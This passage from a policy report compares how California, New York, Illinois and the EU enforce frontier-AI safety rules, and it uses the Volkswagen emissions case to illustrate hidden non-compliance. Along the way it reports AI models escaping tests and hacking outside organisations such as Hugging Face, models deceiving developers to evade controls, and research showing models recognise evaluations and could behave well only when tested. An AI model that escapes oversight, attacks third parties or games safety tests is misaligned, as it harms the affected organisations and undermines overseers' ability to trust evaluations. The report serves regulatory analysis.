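| Who checks compliance? | Nobody routinely | DIGIT, from the documents it receives | A private auditor, yearly from 2028 |
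| Who sues? | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Investigation is the weakest part of the design. The California and New York acts do not explicitly authorize anyone to enter a developer's offices, demand its test records or run its models, so an investigator would have to rely on the general powers of the attorney general. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

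### Developers write the promises

The states set almost none of the technical content. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The developer chooses the tests, the danger thresholds and the response when a model crosses one. It must also describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practice.

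That last requirement could give voluntary standards some legal force. If a developer promises in its framework to follow a NIST test method and then doesn't, the attorney general can sue. But developers are free to promise less. A commitment to "appropriate testing" is harder to check, and harder to break, than a commitment to ten attempts at every question in a biology test, so the penalty gives lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague. A developer can also change its framework and wait up to 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

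New York's wording is slightly stricter. It requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how a developer handles each subject, while California's requires them to describe only how the developer "approaches" it. DIGIT could use its rule-making power to specify how much detail is enough.

Supporters of leaving the content to developers argue that developers know their models best and that detailed rules would soon be out of date. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that transparency laws can also produce evidence for better rules later, provided governments can verify what companies tell them. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible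 Innovation, objects that California has no systematic way to verify this information. The group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The laws are more specific about compute. They count the compute used in the original training run together with any used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, a point left ambiguous in the federal reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024. They do not mention training data generated by an older model, abandoned runs or repeated calculations, and they do not specify how accurate an estimate has to be.

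Neither the California nor the New York act requires a developer to send the state its compute total. National Law Review advises companies to record their computing assumptions in an internal memorandum. In New York, DIGIT could ask for that record, because a developer's registration statement must contain whatever information the office requires. In California, the Department of Technology must consider whether outsiders can verify which models the law covers, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

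### SB 53's first year

According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so the frameworks published in 2026 are not by themselves evidence that the law changed much. The law added a possible penalty for developers that break their frameworks. There is no public record of a lawsuit under the act so far. There is also no official count of incidents, because the emergency services office's duty to report annually begins only in January 2027, and its first report will contain anonymised totals.

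In the best-known incident of the year, OpenAI's escaped models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said that the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

A break-in at another company with no injuries and modest losses can easily fall outside the definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts, but such a risk must involve possible mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get round its controls counts only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Thieves could also copy a frontier model's weights without triggering a report, unless somebody was hurt. New York's act and the engrossed Illinois bill use the same definition,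 so their shorter deadlines would not have helped.

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to close part of this gap. The company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behavior that could breach a third party's security and expose confidential information. It had opposed California's previous AI safety bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho's outlet that Newsom should have signed the earlier one.

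The quarterly summaries may not fill the gap either. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that they could become a formality unless the emergency services office analyses them to better understand the risks. That analysis requires people who know how the tests work. Ziosi's report calls for stronger evaluation capacity in California. Since contributing to it, one author has joined the emergency services office, another has gone to Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI, a small sign of the competition for people with this expertise.

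### A $1 million fine against a week's delay

Suppose that a developer earns $50 billion a year and expects 1% of that from a new product. It has promised to finish a safety test before release, and the test would delay the launch by a week. The delay puts off

$500 million / 52 ≈ $9.6 million

of revenue. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million. The deterrence condition, p × F > G, therefore fails even if punishment is certain, and it would still fail at the $3 million maximum for a repeat.

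The $9.6 million probably overstates the gain, because revenue is not profit and many customers would buy a week later. If the delay permanently cost the developer only a tenth of the week's revenue, the gain would be $960,000. The maximum fine would then deter the breach only if the chance of punishment was above 96%, which is far higher than any enforcement system for hidden tests achieves.

Repeat penalties narrow the gap somewhat. A developer that skipped the test might also publish a false statement about following its framework and omit a required result from its release report. If a New York court counted these as three violations, the maximum penalty would be $7 million. A fourth would raise it to $10 million, just above the week's revenue. California's limit is $1 million per violation, so reaching $10 million would take ten. Neither act specifies how to count violations, such as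 whether using an untested model internally for 60 days is one violation or several.

Reputation could matter more than the fines, but customers can react only to breaches that someone discovers. A developer with $50 billion in revenue would lose $10 million if 0.02% of its sales went elsewhere, and proof that it had lied about a weapons test could easily cost it more.

### Whistleblowers as a means of detection

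Employees are the people most likely to know that a company has skipped a test. If 20 of them know and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

Real colleagues influence one another, so the 64% figure is only a guide, but it is far above the one-in-fifty chance of detection that seemed plausible for an outside inspector. Whistleblowers can therefore make up for weak inspection, but the fine is still too small. At a 64% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $15 million to deter a violation that gains $9.6 million.

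SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who report a substantial danger or a violation of the act. Breaking a published framework is a violation, so an employee who knows the company skipped a promised test can report it without also showing that the model is dangerous. If an employee proves that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

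However, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final text covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains the model and notices a missing test may not be among them. If only four of the 20 who know are covered and the others stay silent, the chance of a report falls from 64% to about 19%. This overstates the fall, because SB 53 expressly preserves other employees' right to report violations under the state's general whistleblower law. But they may still be reluctant to risk their careers when their protection depends on how a lawyer reads two statutes.

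The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, although anyone can report an incident to DIGIT. The omission is notable because the Act doesn't require audits either. Illinois protects whistleblowers and requires confidential reporting channels, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

### What Illinois's auditors will check

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent check. From 1 January 2028, large developers must pay a third party to audit their compliance every year. Advocates had wanted audits in the California and New York laws too, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Wiener predicted that audits could return to California under its next governor (Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026)).

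The engrossed bill gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviation, assess the company's internal controls and describe the audit methods. The lead auditor signs the report. This would make a skipped test much harder to hide, because the developer would have to deceive an auditor who had read its internal records.

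The audit still measures the developer against its own framework, so a company could pass by keeping undemanding promises. The bill requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have spent decades developing these for company finances, but they barely exist for frontier AI. MultiState notes that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build the expertise. Unless a standards body or the state writes a method before then, the first auditors will largely have to invent their own.

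The developer also chooses the auditor, as banks chose their credit-rating agencies, and the state would have trouble noticing if the auditor were lenient. Under the engrossed bill, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Even the agency and attorney general are entitled only to a redacted report. A regulator that could read the full report or choose the auditor would be a stronger check.

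### A financial regulator as host

New York's office, DIGIT, has more discretion than either emergency agency. The rule-making clause lets it consider additional reporting and publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. DIGIT could probably require every developer to report its training compute, how many attempts a model had at each test question and which safeguards were switched on. This would create a common standard for reporting evaluations, though the state would still not decide which scores are acceptable.

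A New York developer also needs DIGIT's agreement on the schedule for its internal-risk summaries, while a California developer can choose any reasonable schedule and notify the state.

DFS is a plausible choice for this work. Bank supervisors are used to asking companies for confidential records and protecting them. DFS also has experience with computer security and already advises financial companies on frontier AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026) describes it as a major player in both fields. But the RAISE Act does not explicitly authorize DFS to examine AI developers as it examines banks, and a developer could challenge such an examination.

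Another advantage is that large developers must share DIGIT's operating costs, so the office need not compete with hospitals and schools for funding. The act doesn't set a budget or a number of staff. If the office cost $10 million a year and ten developers registered, they would pay an average of $1 million each, or 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. California's SB 53 imposes no such fee. A drawback of New York's approach is that an office funded by only a handful of companies can expect objections from all of them whenever it tries to expand.

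The fine for failing to register is much smaller. At $1,000 a day, a developer that ignored the requirement for a full year would owe $365,000 plus its unpaid share of the costs. This breach is easy to detect, though, because DIGIT must publish a list of the large developers that have filed.

The most serious objection is that DFS knows companies that use AI better than companies that build it. A financial supervisor may recognise weak internal controls or poor network security, but it has little reason to employ people who can judge a biological-weapons test or look for signs that a model is deceiving its developer. The governor's office said in its announcement of the RAISE Act, *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety* (EIN Presswire), that the new office would assess large developers. The statute gives the new office documents to review but no right to test a model.

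New York has tried to fill the gap with a new research centre at Binghamton University. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the centre will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review frameworks. It has $55 million in donations and capital, more than three times CAISI's 2026 funding, although the money may have to last for years and pay for buildings and equipment. This arrangement has some of the advantages of keeping testers separate from the body that enforces the rules. However, unless New York adds a right of access, the centre will depend on developers' goodwill for access to unreleased models, as CAISI does.

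Governor Kathy Hochul is considering other additions, including "kill switches" that could isolate or shut down a model that acted out of control, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). Requiring them would go beyond enforcing developers' promises. DFS would need engineers to write rules on how fast a switch must work, which copies of a model it must reach and how to test it without shutting down every customer's service.

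## The European Union: a regulator, a code of practice and private standards committees

New York's new AI office can demand documents from developers but has no right to test their models. The European Commission's AI Office can do both under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. It can also order developers to correct problems, and the Commission can fine them. Experts convened by the AI Office wrote the Act's code of practice for the most capable models, while private committees are writing its standards for most other regulated AI.

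### Who is responsible for what

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can serve many different purposes. The AI Office supervises the companies that provide them. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, which are AI products that either serve a purpose the Act treats as sensitive, such as selecting job applicants, or form a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

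The detailed standards for high-risk systems come from CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies. CENELEC covers electrical technology, and CEN covers most other fields. Their joint committee on AI is called JTC 21.

Many products combine a model and a system. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amends the AI Act, gives the AI Office sole authority over most systems built by the same corporate group as their underlying general-purpose model. A national authority generally still oversees a recruitment tool that a small company builds on another company's model.

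| | General-purpose models | High-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the details? | Independent experts, at the AI Office's invitation | CEN and CENELEC, through JTC 21 |
| In what form? | A voluntary code of practice | Harmonised standards |
| What does following it achieve? | Helps a provider show compliance | Presumption of compliance, once the Commission has cited the standard |
| Who enforces the law? | AI Office | Mostly national authorities |
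| From when? | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 at the earliest |

### How a private document gains legal effect

A harmonised standard starts with a formal request from the Commission, which lists the subjects and sets a deadline. If CEN and CENELEC accept, JTC 21 drafts the text. National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, send experts to JTC 21 and later comment and vote on the draft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, CEN and CENELEC are responsible for planning this work.

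Once CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Authorities must then presume that a system conforming to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). An authority can still challenge such a system, but it has to show what is wrong.

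Companies may prove compliance without following the standard, but that is usually harder, so most have a strong reason to follow the committee's text. This doesn't apply to everything JTC 21 writes. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes a guide to the standards that will give no presumption of conformity.

If the committees fail, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself, which create the same presumption. Under Article 41 of the AI Act, it must first have requested a standard, and the standards bodies must have refused, missed the deadline, or delivered something that doesn't meet the request or gives too little protection to fundamental rights. The Commission must also have cited no suitable standard and not expect to cite one within a reasonable period. A provider that departs from the specifications must justify its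 own solution as at least equivalent. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal its own specifications.

Article 41 also covers general-purpose models, but the Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC deals with ten aspects of high-risk systems, such as data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. If the Commission wanted a common specification for biological-weapons tests on frontier models, it would first have to ask a standards body for a standard, and could act only if that body failed to deliver a suitable one.

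### Three years to the first standard

The Commission sent its request in May 2023, before the Act was final, and set a deadline of 30 April 2025. By 2024 the work was behind schedule. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, reported that the committees had trouble agreeing even on which new standards they needed and what each should cover.

CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline. In October 2025 they adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures, with a new target of the last quarter of 2026 (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and they cut the number of stages before publication. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that these shortcuts could undermine consensus. That was a serious risk to take for speed, since broad agreement is one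 of the main reasons to use a private committee.

The standard on quality management, which covers how a company organises its compliance work, was adopted on 12 July 2026, more than three years after the request. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists it as in force from 14 October but records no citation in the Official Journal. Without that citation, following the standard gives a company no presumption of conformity.

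The duties for most high-risk systems were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026. Commission officials told lawmakers that they were not considering common specifications, according to MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays*. That fallback may not have been legally available anyway, because CEN and CENELEC were still promising to deliver the standards.

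On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed changing the law instead (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, gave final approval on 29 June (Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*). The Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties would have started. It delayed the duties by 16 months for most high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for AI in regulated products, to 2 August 2028.

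According to the Omnibus's preamble, the causes were the late standards and member states that were slow to set up their authorities, so the committees weren't the only ones responsible. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to ask the standards bodies for further standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product-safety law together.

There is no evidence that anyone on JTC 21 stalled deliberately, but a company that wanted the duties to start later gained from every month of disagreement. A legislature can avoid that incentive by fixing a starting date and letting the regulator's own text apply until the committee finishes. The EU had most of the legal mechanisms to do this but did not use them.

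### A code of practice in nine months

The detailed rules for general-purpose models came much faster. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting of a Code of Practice. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment. Work began on 30 September 2024 and went through three drafts. The final Code appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late but before the duties for models began that August.

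Developers had good reason to cooperate, because the Act would have let the Commission impose its own common rules if there had been no adequate code by 2 August 2025. This fallback did not require a standards body to fail first.

Only the Code's safety and security chapter concerns frontier risks. It applies to models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Like the American state laws, the chapter requires a safety framework. It also requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

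The chapter sets much stricter requirements for evaluations than the state laws do. A signatory must test with enough scientific rigour for the results to be reproducible. It must try to draw out the model's full abilities, with at least the effort and tools a realistic attacker would use, and reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. It must also run lighter tests during development, at points it has set in advance, and send the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release.

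Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to testing it internally, with two exceptions. A signatory can skip the independent tests if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if an early search finds no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty. That exception is sensible while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it could also reward a developer for offering terms that none of them would accept.

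After release, signatories must give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. CAISI gets comparable access only if developers choose to provide it.

The rules on incidents are also stricter than California's. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, within five days. California's law would not necessarily require a report of such a theft.

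*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the code of practice. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

Meta's absence from the Code matters most for outside testing. In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told journalists that the AI Act obliges providers of very capable models to use external experts (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). But *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the Act's text does not mandate third-party evaluations. The explicit requirement is in the Code. A company that hasn't signed can argue that its own tests are enough to comply, and the AI Office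 would have to show why they are not.

The Code is also not a technical standard in the strict sense. It does not specify test questions, a number of attempts or a pass mark, so two competent testers could follow it and reach different results. Each developer also decides what level of risk is acceptable. The Code's requirements often refer to the "state of the art", which lets them rise without a new vote but leaves their meaning open to dispute.

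The contrast between nine months and three years therefore makes the Code look somewhat better than it should. JTC 21 has to write texts that create a legal presumption of conformity, for products ranging from medical devices to recruitment software. The Code creates no such presumption, as the preamble to the Omnibus confirms, and the AI Office can still find a signatory in breach. This may be an advantage for frontier models, because a presumption attached to an outdated test would protect the developer, whereas under the Code the AI Office can ask for a better test.

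### The AI Office as an enforcer

The AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to Soares, it had 145 staff in six teams at that time, with 38 people working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* reports that the safety unit had difficulty recruiting and no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Its current head, Matthieu Delescluse, has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience in the Commission, but none directly in AI safety. The Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University (Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*). These arrangements supply expertise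 that the unit lacks, though part-time advisers cannot run a testing programme.

The AI Office took its first formal step within a month, when it sent out two sets of requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the Office asked leading developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate a model itself.

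A regulator without a working laboratory can use its right of access only through contractors or on the developer's own systems. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission said in September it was building secure test environments and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them.

The first serious case concerned the summer's break-outs, in which OpenAI and Anthropic models attacked outside organisations during tests. The Commission asked both companies about them in October and sent more questions on 6 November. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which ones affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

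Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, but that the office had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies do not always know what their own agents are doing. If so, even an honest developer's reports will be incomplete.

On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against the two companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

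Any case will have to deal with the Act's exemption for research. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that legal experts doubt the Act covers incidents during testing. According to a Commission official cited in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the Commission would not apply the rules to testing as such, but they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. On that reading, a developer could run a careless internal test without breaking the law as long as nothing escaped, and the AI Office would have little reason to investigate until harm had occurred.

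### Large fines and self-reported facts

For model providers, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with revenue of $50 billion could owe

0.03 × $50 billion = $1.5 billion

In the New York example, the same developer gained up to $9.6 million by skipping a test. A $1.5 billion fine deters the developer from skipping it if the chance of punishment is above 0.64%, so a 2% chance is enough. If the developer stood to gain $100 million, the chance would have to exceed 6.7%.

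Those figures are for the maximum fine, which the Commission is unlikely to impose for a first offence. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam says he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. An order to stop offering a product until the company can prove compliance may cost more than a fine.

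Detecting violations still depends heavily on what developers disclose. They must notify the Commission when a model reaches the compute threshold, but they calculate the compute themselves. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three research and advocacy groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament, complain that the most demanding duties rest on self-declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and evaluation results. The AI Office has an anonymous inbox where engineers, contractors and other insiders can report violations and answer follow-up questions. One such report could be more useful than a long questionnaire for discovering that a developer skipped a test.

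The AI Office is part of the Commission, a political body that also negotiates trade agreements. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under another digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate. Commissioners deciding whether to fine OpenAI or Anthropic will have that threat in mind, whatever the safety unit recommends. But they answer to the European Parliament, and a company can challenge their decisions in the EU's courts. Developers had no comparable way to challenge the White House's secret benchmark.

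### Who sits on the committees

A different problem is that nobody elected the members of a private committee that writes text with legal effect. *Bias Baked In* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55% of JTC 21's members worked for companies or consultancies and about 9% for civil society organisations. The employers included American technology companies such as Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google.

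The group is hostile to industry influence, and a count of members does not show who won any argument. The formal votes on a standard also belong to national standards bodies, not to company representatives. But much of the influence lies in drafting, where attendance matters. Large companies can pay engineers to spend years in meetings, which charities and start-ups usually can't afford. The drafting group that CEN and CENELEC planned in October 2025 probably made the imbalance harder to correct, because it drew only on people who were already active.

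Outsiders have trouble checking this work. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, received a complaint about the Commission's handling of the AI standards process. The complainant had asked the Commission about the committees' transparency rules and the diversity of JTC 21's experts. According to the AI Standards Hub, a British information service, anyone who wanted a clear picture of the work used to need access to the meetings, or had to piece together fragments of minutes and draft work programmes. The work became easier to follow once the first drafts went out for public comment.

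For *European AI Standards* (2025), Kilian, Jäck and Ebel studied the process from the perspective of the companies that must comply. They interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and the defence company Helsing, focusing particularly on start-ups and smaller firms. The companies grouped as "industry" on a committee have quite different interests. For example, a detailed documentation rule may be a minor cost for Microsoft but a serious one for a company of 20 people.

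### Two rulings on standards as law

The EU Court of Justice has twice had to rule on the legal status of harmonised standards. The first case, *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), began with a youth centre in Dublin whose floors and ceilings cracked. The builder blamed pyrite in the crushed stone that Irish Asphalt had supplied, and the dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such material. Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret a document written by a private body.

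The Court held that it could rule on what a harmonised standard means. It reasoned that such standards form part of EU law because the Commission requests them, supervises the process and gives them legal effect by citing them. The ruling increased judicial control over standards and gave the Commission a reason to check them more closely before citing them, which takes time.

In the second case, *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' copyright. The General Court, the EU's lower court, agreed with the Commission, but the Court of Justice overruled that decision. It found an overriding public interest in letting people read the standards, because they are part of EU law.

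The Court left the copyright in place and did not decide who should pay for writing standards. CEN and CENELEC's members earn part of their income by selling standards, so free access threatens their funding. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act implementation risks* (2024) listed the ruling as a threat to the AI standards, along with delays and disputes over alignment with international standards. But free access is particularly useful for AI evaluations, because independent researchers can find flaws in a test method only if they can read it.

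Under both rulings, private committees still write the standards. A court can interpret a vague requirement and order its publication, but it cannot add a test that a committee left out.

### The case for the committees

Supporters of the standards bodies answer first that the bodies need industry's expertise. Engineers who build AI systems know which requirements can be tested, and the AI Office could not hire enough of them to cover every regulated product. EU law also requires standards bodies to encourage participation by small companies, consumers, trade unions and environmental groups, and the EU helps to fund organisations that represent them. These groups can therefore take part, but they have less staff time for it than a large developer does.

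The second argument is consensus. Companies are more likely to follow a standard they helped write. National bodies that approve a European standard must withdraw their own conflicting ones, so a manufacturer can use one standard throughout the single market. CEN and CENELEC maintain that their fast-track measures still produce inclusive standards. But consensus works best when participants disagree only about details, and the Joint Research Centre found that on AI they disagreed about which subjects to cover.

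The third argument is international acceptance. CEN and CENELEC cooperate with the global standards bodies ISO and IEC and can adopt their texts, so companies don't have to meet different requirements in each country. Adopting international texts has been difficult for the AI Act. The main international standard on AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, largely concerns how an organisation meets its own objectives for AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of other people. JTC 21 therefore had to write new text, which was slower than adopting an existing standard.

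These arguments are stronger for a medical device that stays on sale for ten years than for a model that its developer replaces in two months. Frontier developers are also few enough to negotiate with directly, and most of them signed the Code without a standards committee to bring them together. The Code still lacks exact measurement methods. Committees are good at writing those, but only once experts broadly agree on how to measure, and experts do not yet agree for many frontier risks.

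## What car emissions, aircraft and nuclear power show about hidden non-compliance

A regulator can miss cheating even when it has an exact measurement method, which the EU's code of practice still lacks. In the American car-emissions test, a car followed a set driving cycle on rollers in a laboratory while instruments measured its exhaust against a fixed limit. Volkswagen passed this test for years with cars that broke the limit on the road.

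### How Volkswagen passed, and who noticed

Volkswagen's software detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and turned on the full emission controls only during the test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles with this software in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. In normal driving, they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs.

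The people who exposed this were not looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, wanted to use cars sold in America to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could be clean, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the testers. The ICCT hired engineers at West Virginia University for only about $69,000, as Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) recall.

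*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how engineers put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on five Californian routes that covered motorways, cities and steep hills. One car exceeded the limit for nitrogen oxides by a factor of 15 to 35, and another by a factor of 5 to 20. The third stayed at or below the limit except in the hills, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

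The two worst cars also passed tests at the California regulator's certification laboratory. The dirtiest car emitted 0.022 grams per kilometre there, against a limit of about 0.043. On the road, it emitted roughly 30 to 70 times its laboratory figure. Cold engines could not explain the gap, because the engineers had warmed them up before every road test.

The engineers drove the second car almost 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, and its emissions averaged six times the limit. But it complied on flat stretches with the cruise control set to 120 kilometres an hour, so a careless road test might have missed the problem.

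Thompson and colleagues accused nobody and warned against generalising from three cars. Their summary did not name the manufacturers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two worst cars as Volkswagens. Regulators then had to press the company for an explanation. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its cars had a second engine calibration that ran only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The outside researchers had evidence of a discrepancy, but establishing its cause required an authority that could demand answers.

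Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, together about $7,300 per car. If the company had estimated its chance of getting caught at one in fifty, the expected penalty would have been only $146 per car. Recalls and other settlements raised the total cost.

The EPA announced within days of its first violation notice that it would screen cars for such software. Europe was already preparing a road test for the approval of new cars. Members of the working group preparing it supplied most of the European data in ICCT (2014), which combined that data with the American results to cover 15 cars and 97 trips. The test became binding for new car types in September 2017 and at first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. The allowance exists partly because traffic, weather and portable instruments make road results less repeatable.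 The same features make a road test harder for software to recognise, so regulators had to accept less precision to get a test that was harder to cheat.

### AI models that recognise a test

AI evaluations face a similar problem, because a model can often tell a test from real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, including public benchmarks and other tests as well as real conversations and real work by AI agents. They asked models how likely each one was to be a test.

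The main score was the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models at the time, scored 0.83, while the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both models and people did better on agent tasks than on conversations. The 2025 scores may well understate how well current models recognize tests, since those models are far more capable.

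These figures measure how well models can recognise a test when researchers ask them directly. Without being asked, a model may not consider whether it is being tested, or may behave the same way if it does. But the effect on a safety test could be large. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in 10% of real cases, recognises 80% of the test cases and always behaves well in those. The test will then find dangerous behaviour in only 2% of cases.

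A published, fixed test is especially vulnerable because its questions can end up in training data and its format stays the same from one model to the next. A standard could instead publish the method and scoring rules while the tester keeps changing the tasks, some of which could come from real use. The tester could also compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in a sample of ordinary work, as the engineers compared cars' emissions on rollers with their emissions on the road. This comparison would require the developer's usage records, which CAISI has no power to demand.

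Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to cheat emissions tests, but an AI model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the company intending it, since training rewards good behaviour in situations that often look like tests. The developer might then report a misleading pass in good faith, and a larger fine for lying would not help. Penalising developers that fail to check for this difference could help, provided a standard specified how to check.

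### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

Unlike the emissions laboratory, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had much of its checking done inside Boeing, where people could see the design documents and the engineers' doubts. The FAA still did not learn what it needed to know about the 737 MAX.

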